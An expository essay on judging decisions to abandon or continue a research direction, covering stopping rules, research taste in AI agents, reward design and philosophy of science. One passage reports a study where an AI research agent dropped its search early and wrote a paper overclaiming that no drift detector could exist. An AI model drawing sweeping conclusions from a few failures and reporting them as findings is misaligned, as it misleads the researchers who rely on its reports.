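# Evaluating decisions to abandon or persist with a line of research

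## What it means to abandon a line of research

Researchers regularly have to decide whether to keep working on a direction that has disappointed them. Research agents, AI systems that plan, run and interpret experiments over many steps with little human help, now have to make the same decision. Evaluating such a decision means asking whether stopping or continuing was reasonable given what the researcher or agent knew at the time. People find this hard to judge, mainly because they seldom learn what the abandoned work would have produced.

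Suppose a researcher wants to build a detector that warns when a predictive model's incoming data have drifted from its training data. The central idea is to detect this drift from the model's internal activity. The researcher has spent four months on four attempts. The first computed a statistic from the last layer of the network, the second used every layer, the third moved to a larger model, and the fourth trained a small classifier on the same internal signals. As the fifth month is about to begin, none of them has beaten a crude check that ignores the model's internals and just compares the new data with the old.

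The four attempts make up a line of research, which is a sequence of experiments or attempts that share one central idea and one goal. Monday is a decision point, a moment when the researcher could continue, change or drop the line. The end of each earlier attempt was also a decision point, whether or not anybody treated it as one. The researcher could continue by trying a fifth way of reading the internals. They could pause, which means stopping with a stated condition for coming back, such as the release of a model whose internals are easier to read. They could pivot, which means keeping the goal but replacing the main approach. Here that might mean improving the crude check, which has done better than anything else so far. Or they could abandon the work, which means stopping with no plan to return.

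### What exactly stops

"Abandon" is ambiguous unless the researcher says what is being dropped. It could be a single experiment (the run on one noisy dataset), an implementation (the last-layer statistic), an approach (reading the warning off the internals at all) or the whole goal of having a detector. The broader the thing being dropped, the more evidence the decision requires. A corrupted dataset is reason enough to drop an experiment. To drop the approach, the researcher needs some reason to think that the untried ways of reading the internals would fail too, and four failures provide one only if they had a common cause. Dropping the goal requires still more evidence, and in this case the success of the crude check is a reason to keep it.

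So on Monday the researcher might be right to drop the classifier, possibly right to drop the internals, and wrong to drop the detector. A researcher can also make a series of sensible small decisions, such as fixing a bug or collecting more data, within an approach they should have abandoned in month two. A reviewer who looked at each experiment separately would find nothing to object to.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had researchers who wrote those papers grade the results. One question was how to build a drift detector for tabular foundation models, which are large pretrained models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left before the deadline. It kept making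 local repairs, rerunning experiments and adding checks, but never resumed its search for an approach. Instead, it argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper about the negative result. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called the step from a few failed signals to that conclusion "a huge leap".

The agent saw particular methods fail and drew a conclusion about the goal itself. However, the experimenters required a paper and gave the agent no way to abstain, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge may have pushed it towards a negative-results paper.

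Studies also draw the boundaries differently, which matters when comparing their counts. *TraceML* (2026), a comparison of how people and agents develop machine-learning code, defines a pivot as any edit that changes the backbone (the main network), the representation, the objective or the validation scheme. By that definition, the researcher's move from one layer to all layers would probably be a pivot, even though the central idea did not change.

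### Two errors and the evidence they leave

On Monday, the researcher could make the mistake of persisting when the prospects no longer justify it. Often the motive is the four months already spent, which no decision can recover, and the mistake is then called the sunk-cost error. The opposite mistake is premature abandonment, which means stopping when the available evidence still justifies continuing. Which mistake the researcher risks depends on the continuation value, which is the expected benefit of continuing from now, minus the remaining cost and the value of the best other use of the effort.

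The two errors would be easier to balance if both showed up afterwards. They don't.

| Decision | If the line would have worked | If the line would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | A working detector | More failed attempts, on record |
| Stop | No result | No result |

A reviewer looking back a year later can add up the months wasted on continuing a doomed project, but can't tell whether a decision to stop was wise or a serious loss, because the record doesn't show what continuing would have produced. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which data show the outcome only for cases that received one of the possible decisions. Almost all research records have this form.

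Even the top row is less informative than it seems. A researcher who quits after nine months has learned that the line failed for nine months, but it might have succeeded in the tenth. Occasionally another group picks up a dropped line and succeeds, which exposes the mistake, but this can only happen with lines that someone else found attractive enough to try. A laboratory that learns from its own records will therefore find plenty of wasted persistence and hardly any premature abandonment, and it may well tell its staff to quit sooner even if they already quit too soon.

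The same bias can affect a test of AI judgment. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment using real sessions in which the company's researchers worked with its model Claude on open-ended problems. The experimenters picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour that set the session back before it recovered. They showed various Claude models only the work before the detour and asked for a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the human had proposed the better step. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. Anthropic warns that the comparison is not like-for-like, because the human's choice had room for improvement at every moment selected. The sample also depends on the rest of the session revealing the detour. If a researcher dropped a promising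 idea in the first ten minutes and never returned to it, the session would contain little evidence of the loss. The test is therefore mostly evidence about choosing bad directions and tells us much less about abandoning good ones.

One remedy is to run the work that would normally go undone. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six AI models propose small experiments based on seven recent papers, forecast the results and rank the proposals. A separate system then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked lowest. The models' first choices beat random picks at matching the experiment that AI auditors valued most, but Kanke found no evidence that they beat taking whichever experiment the model had written down first. That comparison requires outcomes for the low-ranked proposals. Kanke contrasts the design with studies that run only the best-supported hypotheses in full, which leaves expectations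 about the rest untested at full scale. The resources required limit this approach, since each of these experiments had at most 45 minutes on one graphics processor and a fifth month on the detector would take much more.

### Research agents and research taste

A research agent is a language model running in a loop. At each step the model writes a response, which may contain reasoning, a call to a tool such as a code interpreter, or a final answer. The tool's output is added to the history that the model reads at the next step. The loop runs until the agent submits an answer or reaches a stopping condition. A very simple version is *autoresearch*, a 2026 project by Andrej Karpathy, in which an agent changes training code, trains a model briefly, and keeps the change only if a metric improves.

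That rule determines whether to keep each edit, but not when to abandon a whole family of edits. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) argues that in such systems generally, nobody can tell which directions to abandon from the metric the agent is optimising, and that without outside direction the loop tends to settle into small refinements of its current best configuration.

For now, people mostly set the direction of research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still judged which ideas and results to pursue. The company sorts its agents' output using a list of AI research tasks from the research group Epoch AI. The list's "Decide" phase covers what to work on, what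 to continue and where to allocate resources. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

Researchers call the missing judgment research taste, a term whose meaning has broadened. *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) defines it as roughly the ability to choose good problems, which concerns the start of a project. Anthropic now includes in "research taste and judgment" the ability to tell when an approach is a dead end, which is needed throughout a project. Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, go further and suggest that a researcher's most important contribution is often what they tell the agent to stop doing, because a negative result can mean a flawed method, a faulty evaluation or an interesting finding, and it takes knowledge of the field to tell which. Their paper is a perspective article and offers no measurements, but the agent that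 declared drift detectors impossible fits their description.

Agents can generate research directions in bulk, so, as *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) observes, it matters more to judge which are worth pursuing before the outcomes are known. *TastyBench*, a project to measure taste in language models, describes this taste as a multiplier on computing power, because a model that picks the right experiment learns more from the same hardware. Abandoning hopeless lines early also saves computing power, provided they really are hopeless.

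### Outcome reward and process reward

Supervisors can tell an agent to monitor itself, as do the operators of Station, an environment for open-ended discovery by AI agents. According to *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), their instructions have the agent check whether it is switching between directions after a few failures it does not understand, or endlessly characterising a futile method. The agent must then write a pivot policy and follow it. But the quality of the policy is limited by the judgment of the agent that wrote it, and supervisors want a training signal to improve that judgment.

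Such signals usually enter through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An outcome reward depends on the final result alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it, for a task $x$ and an answer $y$, as

$$R_{\text{out}}(x,y)=\mathbf{1}\{\text{Verifier}(x,y)=\text{correct}\},$$

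which equals 1 if a checker accepts the answer and 0 if not. A process reward gives each of the $T$ steps along the way its own score, $r_t$ for step number $t$, judged in the light of the steps before it, and adds up the scores:

$$R_{\text{process}}=r_1+r_2+\dots+r_T.$$

Outcome rewards are easy to compute where a reliable checker exists, and they are hard to game. But they are sparse, giving only one number for dozens of actions. A naive method divides that number equally among the actions, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026) notes that this credits and blames steps that had nothing to do with the result. Process rewards give finer guidance. In the standard demonstration, on mathematics problems, Lightman and colleagues found that supervising each reasoning step clearly beat supervising the final answer, but it required about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. Usually, though, the step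 scores come from another trained model, which *VeriGate* (2026) warns can be biased, badly calibrated and open to gaming.

Neither outcome rewards nor process rewards fit the decision to stop a project in month five very well. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) sets the outcome reward to zero if the agent submits no valid final answer. Under a rule like that, an agent that stops because it has good evidence of a dead end gets the same reward as one that quits at the first error message. A process reward could separate the two, but somebody has to score the decision to stop. A grader can check a line of algebra against the rules of algebra, but there are no comparable rules for deciding when to stop a project, and the outcome that might have shown whether stopping was right does not exist.

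Some developers use the published record as a substitute. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) pairs papers from the same field and year, treats the one with significantly more citations as the better idea, and trains a judge on the pairs. This method produces many labels, but it leaves out ideas that were dropped before publication, because they have no citations to count.

### Nanda's advice on when to pivot

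People who supervise research have had to teach this judgment without any such signal. Neel Nanda leads a team in mechanistic interpretability (the study of how neural networks work inside) and had supervised more than twenty papers when he described his method in *How I Think About My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025). He lists when to double down and when to pivot among the questions that are far from settled, and his answer depends on what the researcher is trying to do at the time.

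Nanda divides a project into four stages. Ideation is choosing a problem. Exploration is gaining information before the researcher knows the right questions. Understanding is gathering evidence for and against specific hypotheses. Distillation is turning the findings into claims that would persuade a sceptic. He advises researchers to ask themselves often during exploration, "am I getting enough information per unit time?" and to change something if they have learned nothing lately. During understanding, they should ask what they are learning and whether it is relevant. Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they are still exploring but believe they should already have a hypothesis and an obvious next step. He considers it normal, and not a sign of failure, to go back a stage, even from the write-up.

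Under this advice, the detector's count of four failures matters less than it first appears. If the attempts were exploration, and the fourth showed a signal buried in noise, the researcher is still learning and has some reason to go on. If they were four fair tests of one definite hypothesis, they are evidence against it. A supervisor can't tell which of these happened from a log that records only "failed" four times.

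*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Nanda's own team also moved away from the ambitious aim of reverse-engineering networks and towards work that it can test on concrete tasks with today's models. This counts as a pivot if the goal was to make interpretability useful, but as abandonment if the goal was reverse engineering.

*How I Think About My Research Process* presents all this as one person's experience, meant for empirical fields with short feedback loops. A researcher whose attempts each take an afternoon can answer "have I learned anything lately?" every day, whereas the detector project has had only four answers in four months. The answer also doesn't show how valuable the learning is. A researcher can keep learning steadily about a model's internals even though a month's work on the crude check would have produced a good detector.

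## What a good decision to stop looks like

A researcher can keep learning from a project even when the month would be better spent on something else, so the decision has to depend on the continuation value, which is what continuing is worth compared with the alternatives. This value depends only on what can still be gained, so the four months already spent on the drift detector matter only for what they taught the researcher about its prospects.

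### The simplest stopping rule

Suppose a researcher thinks a line of research has probability $p$ of being workable. If it is, each month's attempt succeeds with probability $q$, and a success is worth $R$ and ends the project. If it isn't, every attempt fails. Each month of work costs $c$, and for now the researcher has nothing else useful to do with the time.

The next month brings success only if the line is workable and the attempt succeeds, which has probability $pq$. The month is therefore worth $pqR$ on average and costs $c$. The researcher should continue while $pqR$ is above $c$ and stop when it falls below.

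Each failure lowers $p$. A workable line fails in a given month with probability $1-q$, and an unworkable one always fails, so the overall chance of failure is $p(1-q)+(1-p)$, or $1-pq$. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the line is workable as the share of those failures that come from workable lines:

$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}.$$

The detector is "workable" if some way of reading the model's internals would beat the crude check. Suppose $p=0.3$, $q=0.2$, $R=30$ and $c=1$, so value is measured in months of work.

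| Failures so far | $p$ | Expected payoff of next month, $pqR$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 1.80 | Continue |
| 1 | 0.255 | 1.53 | Continue |
| 2 | 0.215 | 1.29 | Continue |
| 3 | 0.180 | 1.08 | Continue |
| 4 | 0.149 | 0.90 | Stop |

On these numbers, the researcher should give up on the internals on Monday, after the fourth failure.

Stopping a month early or late makes little difference, but a long overrun turns an expected gain into a loss. At the outset, a plan to stop after four failures has a 17.7% chance of success, takes 3.7 months on average and has an expected net gain of 1.63. The expected gain is 1.56 if the researcher plans to stop after three failures and 1.54 after five. A plan to stop only after twelve failures has an expected loss of 1.4.

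### When looking one month ahead is enough

In this model, comparing the payoff and cost of the next month is enough to decide whether to stop. If month five is a poor bet, it can't lead to a good month six, because if month five fails, $p$ falls again and month six is a worse bet. The same is true of each later month, so planning further ahead doesn't change the decision.

*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter on the mathematics of stopping, proves that the one-step rule is optimal for any monotone problem with a fixed last stage. A problem is monotone if, once the one-step comparison favours stopping, it will favour stopping at every later stage whatever happens in between. Problems without a fixed last stage need an extra condition, which holds here because the payoff is bounded and the costs only accumulate.

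In other problems, the researcher can trust the comparison only when it favors continuing. If one more month is worth its cost, continuing is right, because working that month and then stopping is better than stopping now. But even if one more month isn't worth its cost, two or three together might be. Suppose the first month goes on building apparatus and can't produce a success, while an attempt in the second month would succeed half the time on a workable line. With $p=0.3$ and $R=30$, the first month costs 1 and returns nothing, so a researcher looking only one month ahead would never begin. The two months together, however, cost 2 and return 4.5 on average.

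The chapter's example is a fishing trip on which the angler pays for time. If the remaining fish get no easier to catch over time, the one-step rule is optimal. If they get easier, an angler who follows the rule can go home too soon. Success often gets easier in the same way during the early months of a project, because the researcher is still building tools and getting to know the field. A failed attempt can also be encouraging if it shows a signal too faint to use, and the researcher should then raise $p$. A model that records only success or failure leaves this out.

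The rule also assumes that the researcher knows $q$. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) drops that assumption. Its solver can spend resources to think up new approaches, each workable or flawed. Workable approaches succeed faster if the problem is easy, but the solver doesn't know whether it is, and so can't tell how strongly a failure counts against an approach. If $p$ again starts at 0.3 and attempts on a workable approach succeed half the time, four failures reduce $p$ to about 3%. If attempts succeed one time in ten, four failures reduce it to about 22%.

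If the solver's second approach fails too, the problem begins to look hard, which would make the earlier failures weaker evidence against the first approach than they seemed. Wu shows that the best policy for a solver who doesn't know the difficulty alternates between trying new approaches and going back to abandoned ones, whereas a solver who knows it never goes back. A few fruitless months on the crude check might therefore be a reason to reopen the work on internals, so the researcher would do better to pause that work, with notes, than to delete it.

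### Good decisions that turn out badly

A workable line fails four times in a row with probability $0.8^4$, so the rule drops about 41% of workable lines. Out of 100 lines like the detector, 30 are workable, and about 18 of those succeed within four months. Of the roughly 82 lines the researcher drops, 70 were hopeless and about 12 were workable.

Any researcher who is willing to stop will drop some workable lines. Someone who later learned which 12 of the dropped lines were workable could call each of those decisions a blunder. But when the researcher stopped, nothing distinguished those 12 from the 70 unworkable lines, and each dropped line had only a 15% chance of being workable. To lose fewer than 10% of workable lines, the researcher would have to wait for eleven failures before dropping any line, and the average project would then lose 0.84.

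A researcher who continues into month five has a 3% chance of succeeding that month. If they succeed, their colleagues will probably admire their persistence, even though continuing was a bad bet.

The quality of a decision therefore depends on what the researcher knew and how they used it. A researcher can misjudge the evidence, for example by refusing to lower $p$ after a fair test failed. They can also judge the evidence correctly but then make the wrong comparison, for example by counting the months already spent on the project. The outcome of one project is poor evidence of whether the researcher made either mistake.

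Engineers who propose internet standards seem to abandon good ideas at an even higher rate than in the example. In *Learning When to Quit*, Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino (2018) fitted a richer version of this model to 14,444 proposals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the voluntary organisation that develops the internet's protocols. Each revision replaces a month's attempt, and success means reaching a consensus to publish. They estimated that 59% of proposals were publishable, and that a publishable proposal had a 17% chance of reaching consensus with each revision. Yet only 31% of the publishable proposals were published.

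Ganglmair and colleagues explain the loss by the modest payoff from most publishable ideas and the high value of their authors' time. Their result shows that sensible people could abandon most of their good ideas, but not that these people were sensible. The model assumes that they correctly weighed the value of their time against the likely payoff, and it infers that value from when they stopped. If they gave up too easily, the model would overestimate the value of their time.

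### Other uses of the month

So far we have assumed that the researcher has nothing else to do. Suppose instead that a month on the crude check would bring a net gain of 0.5. Spending another month on the internals means giving that up, so the month must be worth at least 1.5 instead of 1. After one failure, the next month on the internals is worth 1.53, which is just enough to continue. After two failures it is worth 1.29, so the researcher should switch to the crude check.

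When the researcher has an alternative worth half a month's work, they should stop after two failures instead of four, which raises the share of workable lines they drop from 41% to 64%. If they overlook the alternative and continue to the fourth failure, they end up 0.21 worse off on average than if they had never worked on the internals. Whether four failures were too many therefore depends partly on what else the researcher could have worked on, which is unlikely to appear in a project log.

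Choosing between the internals and the crude check is an explore-exploit trade-off. The crude check is an option whose value the researcher roughly knows. The value of working on the internals is uncertain, but the work brings information as well as a chance of success. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) studied a version with several players, each choosing between a safe option and a risky one that might produce a reward after a random delay. It found that players experiment too little, because each leaves some of the work to the others. Information is also worth more when there is longer to use it. In the worked example, a success brings a single gain and the project ends. If a working detector could be adapted for a dozen other models, the researcher should count those gains too and accept more failures. *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of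 how scientific labs allocate their resources, found in simulations that the labs' output and citations would have fallen substantially if they had not explored.

Option value is the value of being able to choose later, after learning more. The freedom to quit is an option. With it, the researcher expects to gain 1.63, whereas one who commits to twelve attempts expects to lose 1.4. An option can also make a test worth running when another attempt isn't. On Monday, $p$ is 0.149, and a fifth ordinary attempt isn't worth the month it would take. Suppose a test could settle whether the internals approach is workable. If it is, the researcher can carry on until they succeed, which takes five months on average and nets the equivalent of 25 months of work. If it isn't, they stop. The test would be worth 0.149 times 25, or about 3.7 months of work, even though it can't produce a detector itself.

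### Doing the informative steps first

In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2018) bases a way of working on tests like that. He advises doing the steps of a project in order, starting with those that give the most information per unit of time. Most people are tempted to start with what they already know how to do. Steinhardt used to do this, and he would often finish the easy parts only to find an obstacle in the hard part that made that work useless.

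Suppose the detector needs a data pipeline and a usable signal in the internals. The pipeline takes three months to build and works with probability 0.9. The signal takes one month to look for and turns up with probability 0.3. The chance that both succeed is 27% in either order. But a researcher who builds the pipeline first spends 3.9 months on average before finishing or giving up, while one who looks for the signal first spends 1.9. When there is no signal, the first researcher usually finds out after four months and the second after one. The second also has less work to abandon, which should make stopping easier.

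Sometimes an easier task should come before a harder one. In one of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, and a hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. Doing the easy task first has a 10% chance of saving four hours, which is 24 minutes on average. Doing the hard one first has a 60% chance of saving 30 minutes, or 18 minutes on average, so the easy task should come first. This assumes that failure shows only at the end of a task. If it could show at any moment, the hard task would reveal failures slightly faster and should go first.

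Often the researcher can get most of the information without finishing the step. Before building the full dataset, they can download a few thousand examples, look at several by hand and compute some summary statistics. They can also estimate the upper limit on performance by cheating on a difficult component. For the detector, this might mean training the classifier on the test data, answers included. If it still can't beat the crude check, better training won't help that classifier, although another way of reading the internals might work.

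Steinhardt also asks why each attempt failed. He reports once spending months on approaches that all failed for the same reason, although the data he had within a couple of weeks was enough to show this. In the worked example, four unexplained failures only halve $p$, whereas an argument that every version of the approach must fail would bring it close to zero at once. He holds such arguments to a high standard, and doesn't count losing enthusiasm after a few failures as a reason to rule anything out.

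The evidence that the method works is his own record. He made little progress for over a year before adopting it and then finished a project every four months on average, though he says other changes helped too.

### How far the answer depends on guesses

In real research, researchers know only $c$ with much confidence, and even $c$ leaves out the opportunity cost. They have to guess $p$, $q$ and $R$, and the guesses matter a great deal.

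| Change to the worked example | When to stop | Workable lines dropped |
|---|---|---|
| None | After 4 failures | 41% |
| $p$, $q$ or $R$ halved | Before starting | All |
| $q$ doubled to 0.4 | After 4 failures | 13% |
| $R$ doubled to 60 | After 7 failures | 21% |
| $p$ doubled to 0.6 | After 10 failures | 11% |

Doubling $q$ doesn't change the stopping point, because success next month becomes more likely but each failure is also stronger evidence against the line. Doubling $p$ moves the stopping point six months later. Two competent supervisors could easily disagree about whether the detector started with a 15% or a 60% chance of being workable. The one who chose 15% would say that the researcher should never have begun, and the one who chose 60% would say that they were giving up six months early.

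Even with data on thousands of proposals, Ganglmair and colleagues' estimates of $p$ ranged from 0.32 to 0.75, depending on which proposals they included and what they assumed about costs. A researcher with one project and a hunch is unlikely to estimate it more precisely. They can at least write down their guesses before the first attempt, so that a reviewer can later distinguish a bad guess from a bad comparison.

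Overestimating $p$ can do more harm than underestimating it. If the true $p$ is 0.3 and the researcher believes it is 0.6, they plan for ten failures and lose 0.31 on average, when they could have gained 1.63. If they believe it is 0.15, they never start and forgo the 1.63. Ganglmair and colleagues likewise found, in simulations with their fitted model, that overconfidence did more harm than pessimism. A pessimist can lose at most what the line was worth, but an optimist's losses can keep growing for as long as the optimism lasts. When $R$ is enormous, though, a line nobody starts may be worth far more than a few wasted months.

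The probability of success, $p$, matters much less in the common situation where a researcher can always drop a project and search for another. INSEAD Knowledge's *When to Abandon an Unresolved Project* summarises a model of this situation by Ilia Tsetlin, Kevin McCardle and Robert Winkler. In the model, the best time to stop hardly depends on $p$ when $p$ is below about 50%. It depends instead on how quickly new projects turn up and how quickly good ones succeed.

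A simplified calculation suggests why. If $q$ stays at 0.2, finding a new line takes one month, and the researcher wants as many successes per year as possible, they should drop each line after three failures, whether $p$ is 0.3 or 0.05. If finding a new line takes six months, they should drop each line after seven failures when $p$ is 0.3 and after six when it is 0.05. The difference is small because a low $p$ counts against the replacement as much as against the current line. This reasoning doesn't apply when the alternative is quite different, like the crude check.

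Researchers can estimate both speeds from their own past projects, but they know how long success took only for the lines they stayed with until it came. They are more likely to have dropped good lines that were slow to succeed, so a researcher who averages over past successes will think that good lines succeed faster than they do and will quit too early.

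## Whether reason can ever require a researcher to stop

A stopping rule gives a researcher a reason to stop only if they accept the guesses behind it. After the fourth failure on the drift detector, someone who wants to continue can always say that the idea needs more time, and occasionally they will be right. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether anyone can call such a person irrational.

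### Lakatos and Feyerabend

In *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1978) pointed out that scientists don't drop a theory just because an observation contradicts it. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, astronomers knew that it couldn't properly explain the moon's motion, but they kept working on the theory. Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. A programme has a "hard core" of assumptions that its supporters won't give up, which for the Newtonians were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. It also has a "protective belt" of other hypotheses, which they can change when a prediction fails.

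A programme is progressive as long as it keeps predicting new facts and some of the predictions come true. It is degenerating when its supporters only explain facts after somebody has found them. The hard core of the detector project is the idea that drift shows up in the model's internals. Suppose that after the third failure the researcher predicts that a trained classifier will pick up a faint signal that the simpler statistics missed. If the classifier finds it, Lakatos could count that as progress, even though the detector still performs worse than the crude check. If the researcher only makes a new excuse after each failure, the programme is degenerating.

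Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating research programme. He thought it very difficult to tell when a programme has degenerated hopelessly, because nobody should demand progress at every step and a programme that has fallen far behind can still recover.

In *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970), Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's standard forbids nothing. A programme that looks degenerate now may be about to enter a long period of success, so the standard has practical force only if it comes with a time limit. But whatever the limit, a researcher can ask why they shouldn't wait a little longer. Lakatos had made much the same complaint about people who reject a theory at its first failed prediction.

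Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused appraising a programme with advising people what to do about it. He held that a researcher can rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, provided they don't deny its poor record. In his words, "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk." On this view, reason never requires the researcher to stop. But Lakatos also thought that journal editors should refuse to publish these researchers' papers and that foundations should refuse to fund them.

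The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) compares a standard that only appraises to a police force that can never make an arrest, and considers Feyerabend's dilemma still unsolved. Lakatos's advice to foundations would let them enforce the standard by withholding money, but it exposes them to Feyerabend's objection. In an awkward case the encyclopedia describes, Peter Urbach argued in 1974, with Lakatos's encouragement, that the programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported large rises in scores from one generation to the next, which heredity couldn't explain, and the environmental programme moved ahead. This reversal doesn't prove that the 1974 appraisal was unreasonable at the time, but a foundation that acted on it could have withheld money from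 the programme that later moved ahead.

### Why not wait a little longer?

Feyerabend treats any limit as arbitrary, but the limit in the worked example followed from what the researcher believed about the line and what each month cost. After four failures, the reason to stop is that another month would, on average, cost more than it brings in.

An enthusiast can dispute the guesses, but more optimistic ones only postpone the stopping point. The example started with a 30% chance that the line was workable. Someone who started at 90%, with the other numbers unchanged, should stop after 18 failures, and someone who started at 99% should stop after 28. Making a success worth a hundred times as much moves the stopping point from 4 failures to 25. Arguing that success is slow doesn't help much either, because if a workable line succeeds in only 3% of months, another month isn't worthwhile even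 for someone who is certain that the line is workable.

In this model, anyone who admits some doubt, puts a finite value on success and gives up something for each attempt will eventually have to stop if the attempts keep failing. Feyerabend is right that the number of failures alone doesn't determine when. A researcher can also avoid having to stop by raising the value they put on success after every failure. Lakatos's demand for an honest record makes that harder, as long as the record includes the researcher's guesses as well as the results.

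An honest record isn't enough to make persistence rational, though, because a person can know the odds exactly and still take a bad bet. A plan to continue until the twelfth failure loses on average, however carefully the researcher records each one. Lakatos could answer that he was appraising programmes and not telling anyone how to spend a year, but researchers still have to make that decision.

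### Accepting an idea and pursuing it

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing whether to accept a theory with whether to pursue it. The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means working on it. Duerr and Fischer explain in *Rationally warranted promise* (2025) that a scientist can pursue an idea without believing it or even thinking it probable. The researcher can accept that the crude check is the best detector available and still work on the internals. They can persist without believing anything the evidence contradicts, but they still need a reason to think the work is worthwhile.

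Laudan looked to the rate of progress for a reason to stop. According to von Eckardt's *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (1990), Laudan's rule is that it is rational to pursue a research tradition if it is improving at solving problems faster than any of its rivals. Duerr and Fischer object that the rate depends partly on how many people are working on the tradition. General relativity stagnated from about 1925 to 1955, when most physicists were working on other things, and then revived. If rapid progress were necessary for an idea to be worth pursuing, the few who stayed with it should have left. But in von Eckardt's wording, rapid progress is only sufficient, so the rule permits people to join the fastest-improving tradition without requiring anyone to leave a slower one.

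Duerr and Fischer propose weighing an idea's likely benefits against its costs. They estimate both from features such as explanatory power, coherence and simplicity, and they expect competent judges to disagree about the weights. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) argues that ideas without the traditional virtues can also be worth pursuing. It gives four examples from physics, including repulsive gravity, where the reason to pursue the idea comes largely from the experimental context. In *Sins of inquiry*, DiMarco and Khalifa start from whether others could justifiably criticise a researcher for pursuing an idea. Duerr and Fischer reply that a list of obligations and prohibitions doesn't help with the usual choice, which is between two flawed projects.

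In *Judging the Worth of Pursuing*, Penn and Bauer (2025) propose evaluating a project by how well it responds as the experiments and models around it change, and adjusting its support over time. This makes each decision less consequential, because a funder who halves a project's budget can still learn from the work that continues. These proposals help a researcher estimate the chance and value of success, but none is enough by itself to determine when to stop.

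Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, offer the general formula that it is rational for Y to pursue X if and only if doing so serves a set of goals Z. The answer can depend on who Y is, because one researcher has to choose between the internals and the crude check this month, while a field can pursue both.

### Six researchers and two approaches

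In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a community can do worse if every scientist works on the approach most likely to succeed. Suppose six researchers want a drift detector and each has time for one attempt. Improving the crude check has a 60% chance of being workable and reading the internals has a 30% chance, independently of each other. On a workable approach, each attempt succeeds half the time. If $n$ people work on the crude check, the chance that at least one succeeds is

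$$0.6\,(1-0.5^n),$$

and for the internals 0.3 replaces 0.6.

| On the crude check | On the internals | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 59.1% |
| 5 | 1 | 64.4% |
| 4 | 2 | 66.1% |
| 3 | 3 | 65.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 60.5% |
| 0 | 6 | 29.5% |

Each researcher has a 30% chance of succeeding with the crude check and a 15% chance with the internals. If all six choose the crude check because their own odds are better there, the group has a 59.1% chance of getting a detector. Moving two of them to the internals raises that chance to 66.1%. The sixth person on the crude check adds less than one percentage point, because if that approach is workable, one of the other five will probably succeed.

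Kitcher also argued that ambition can produce a better split than a pure concern for the truth. Suppose only the first person to succeed gets a prize, and everyone on a successful approach has an equal chance of being first. If both approaches succeed, each is equally likely to have succeeded first. With all six people on the crude check, each has a 9.8% chance of the prize. Someone who moves alone to the internals has a 10.6% chance, so they have a reason to move. A second person who followed would cut their own chance from 10.8% to 8.1%. The group therefore settles with five on the crude check and one on the internals, which captures about three quarters of the possible gain.

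Michael Strevens used a similar argument in 2003 to defend science's practice of giving all the credit to the first discoverer. A second discovery of the same thing usually adds little for society, and he argued that in such cases the practice distributes researchers efficiently across approaches.

This doesn't justify persisting indefinitely. If the chance that the internals are workable falls below about 4.5%, the last person working on them would help the group more by joining the other five. Duerr and Fischer discuss a common complaint about encouraging many approaches ("how do you keep the weeds out?") and suggest that a field could admit every idea above some benchmark. In this example, the benchmark depends heavily on the size of the group. With two researchers instead of six, the second should work on the internals only if the chance that they are workable is at least 43%.

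### How stubbornness can help a field

Kitcher considers how to divide researchers between approaches when they know each approach's odds of success. In Kevin Zollman's 2010 simulations, scientists have to learn the odds from their own and each other's results. Each scientist repeatedly tries whichever of two methods looks better and sees the results of the colleagues they are connected to. If everyone sees everyone else's results, an unlucky run with the better method can persuade the whole group to drop it. Nobody then tries it again, so no new results can correct the mistake.

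Groups with fewer connections ended up with the better method more often, though they took longer. Strong initial beliefs also helped, because stubborn scientists kept producing data on a method others had abandoned. But groups with both few connections and strong beliefs did poorly, because they stayed divided too long. Zollman called the helpful condition transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough to prevent a hasty consensus and then ends.

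Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reported in 2017 that having fewer connections helps mainly when the problem is hard to learn about, with few researchers, small samples and methods that differ only slightly. That may well be true of a costly research project with four results in four months, but probably not of one that produces thousands of clear results a day.

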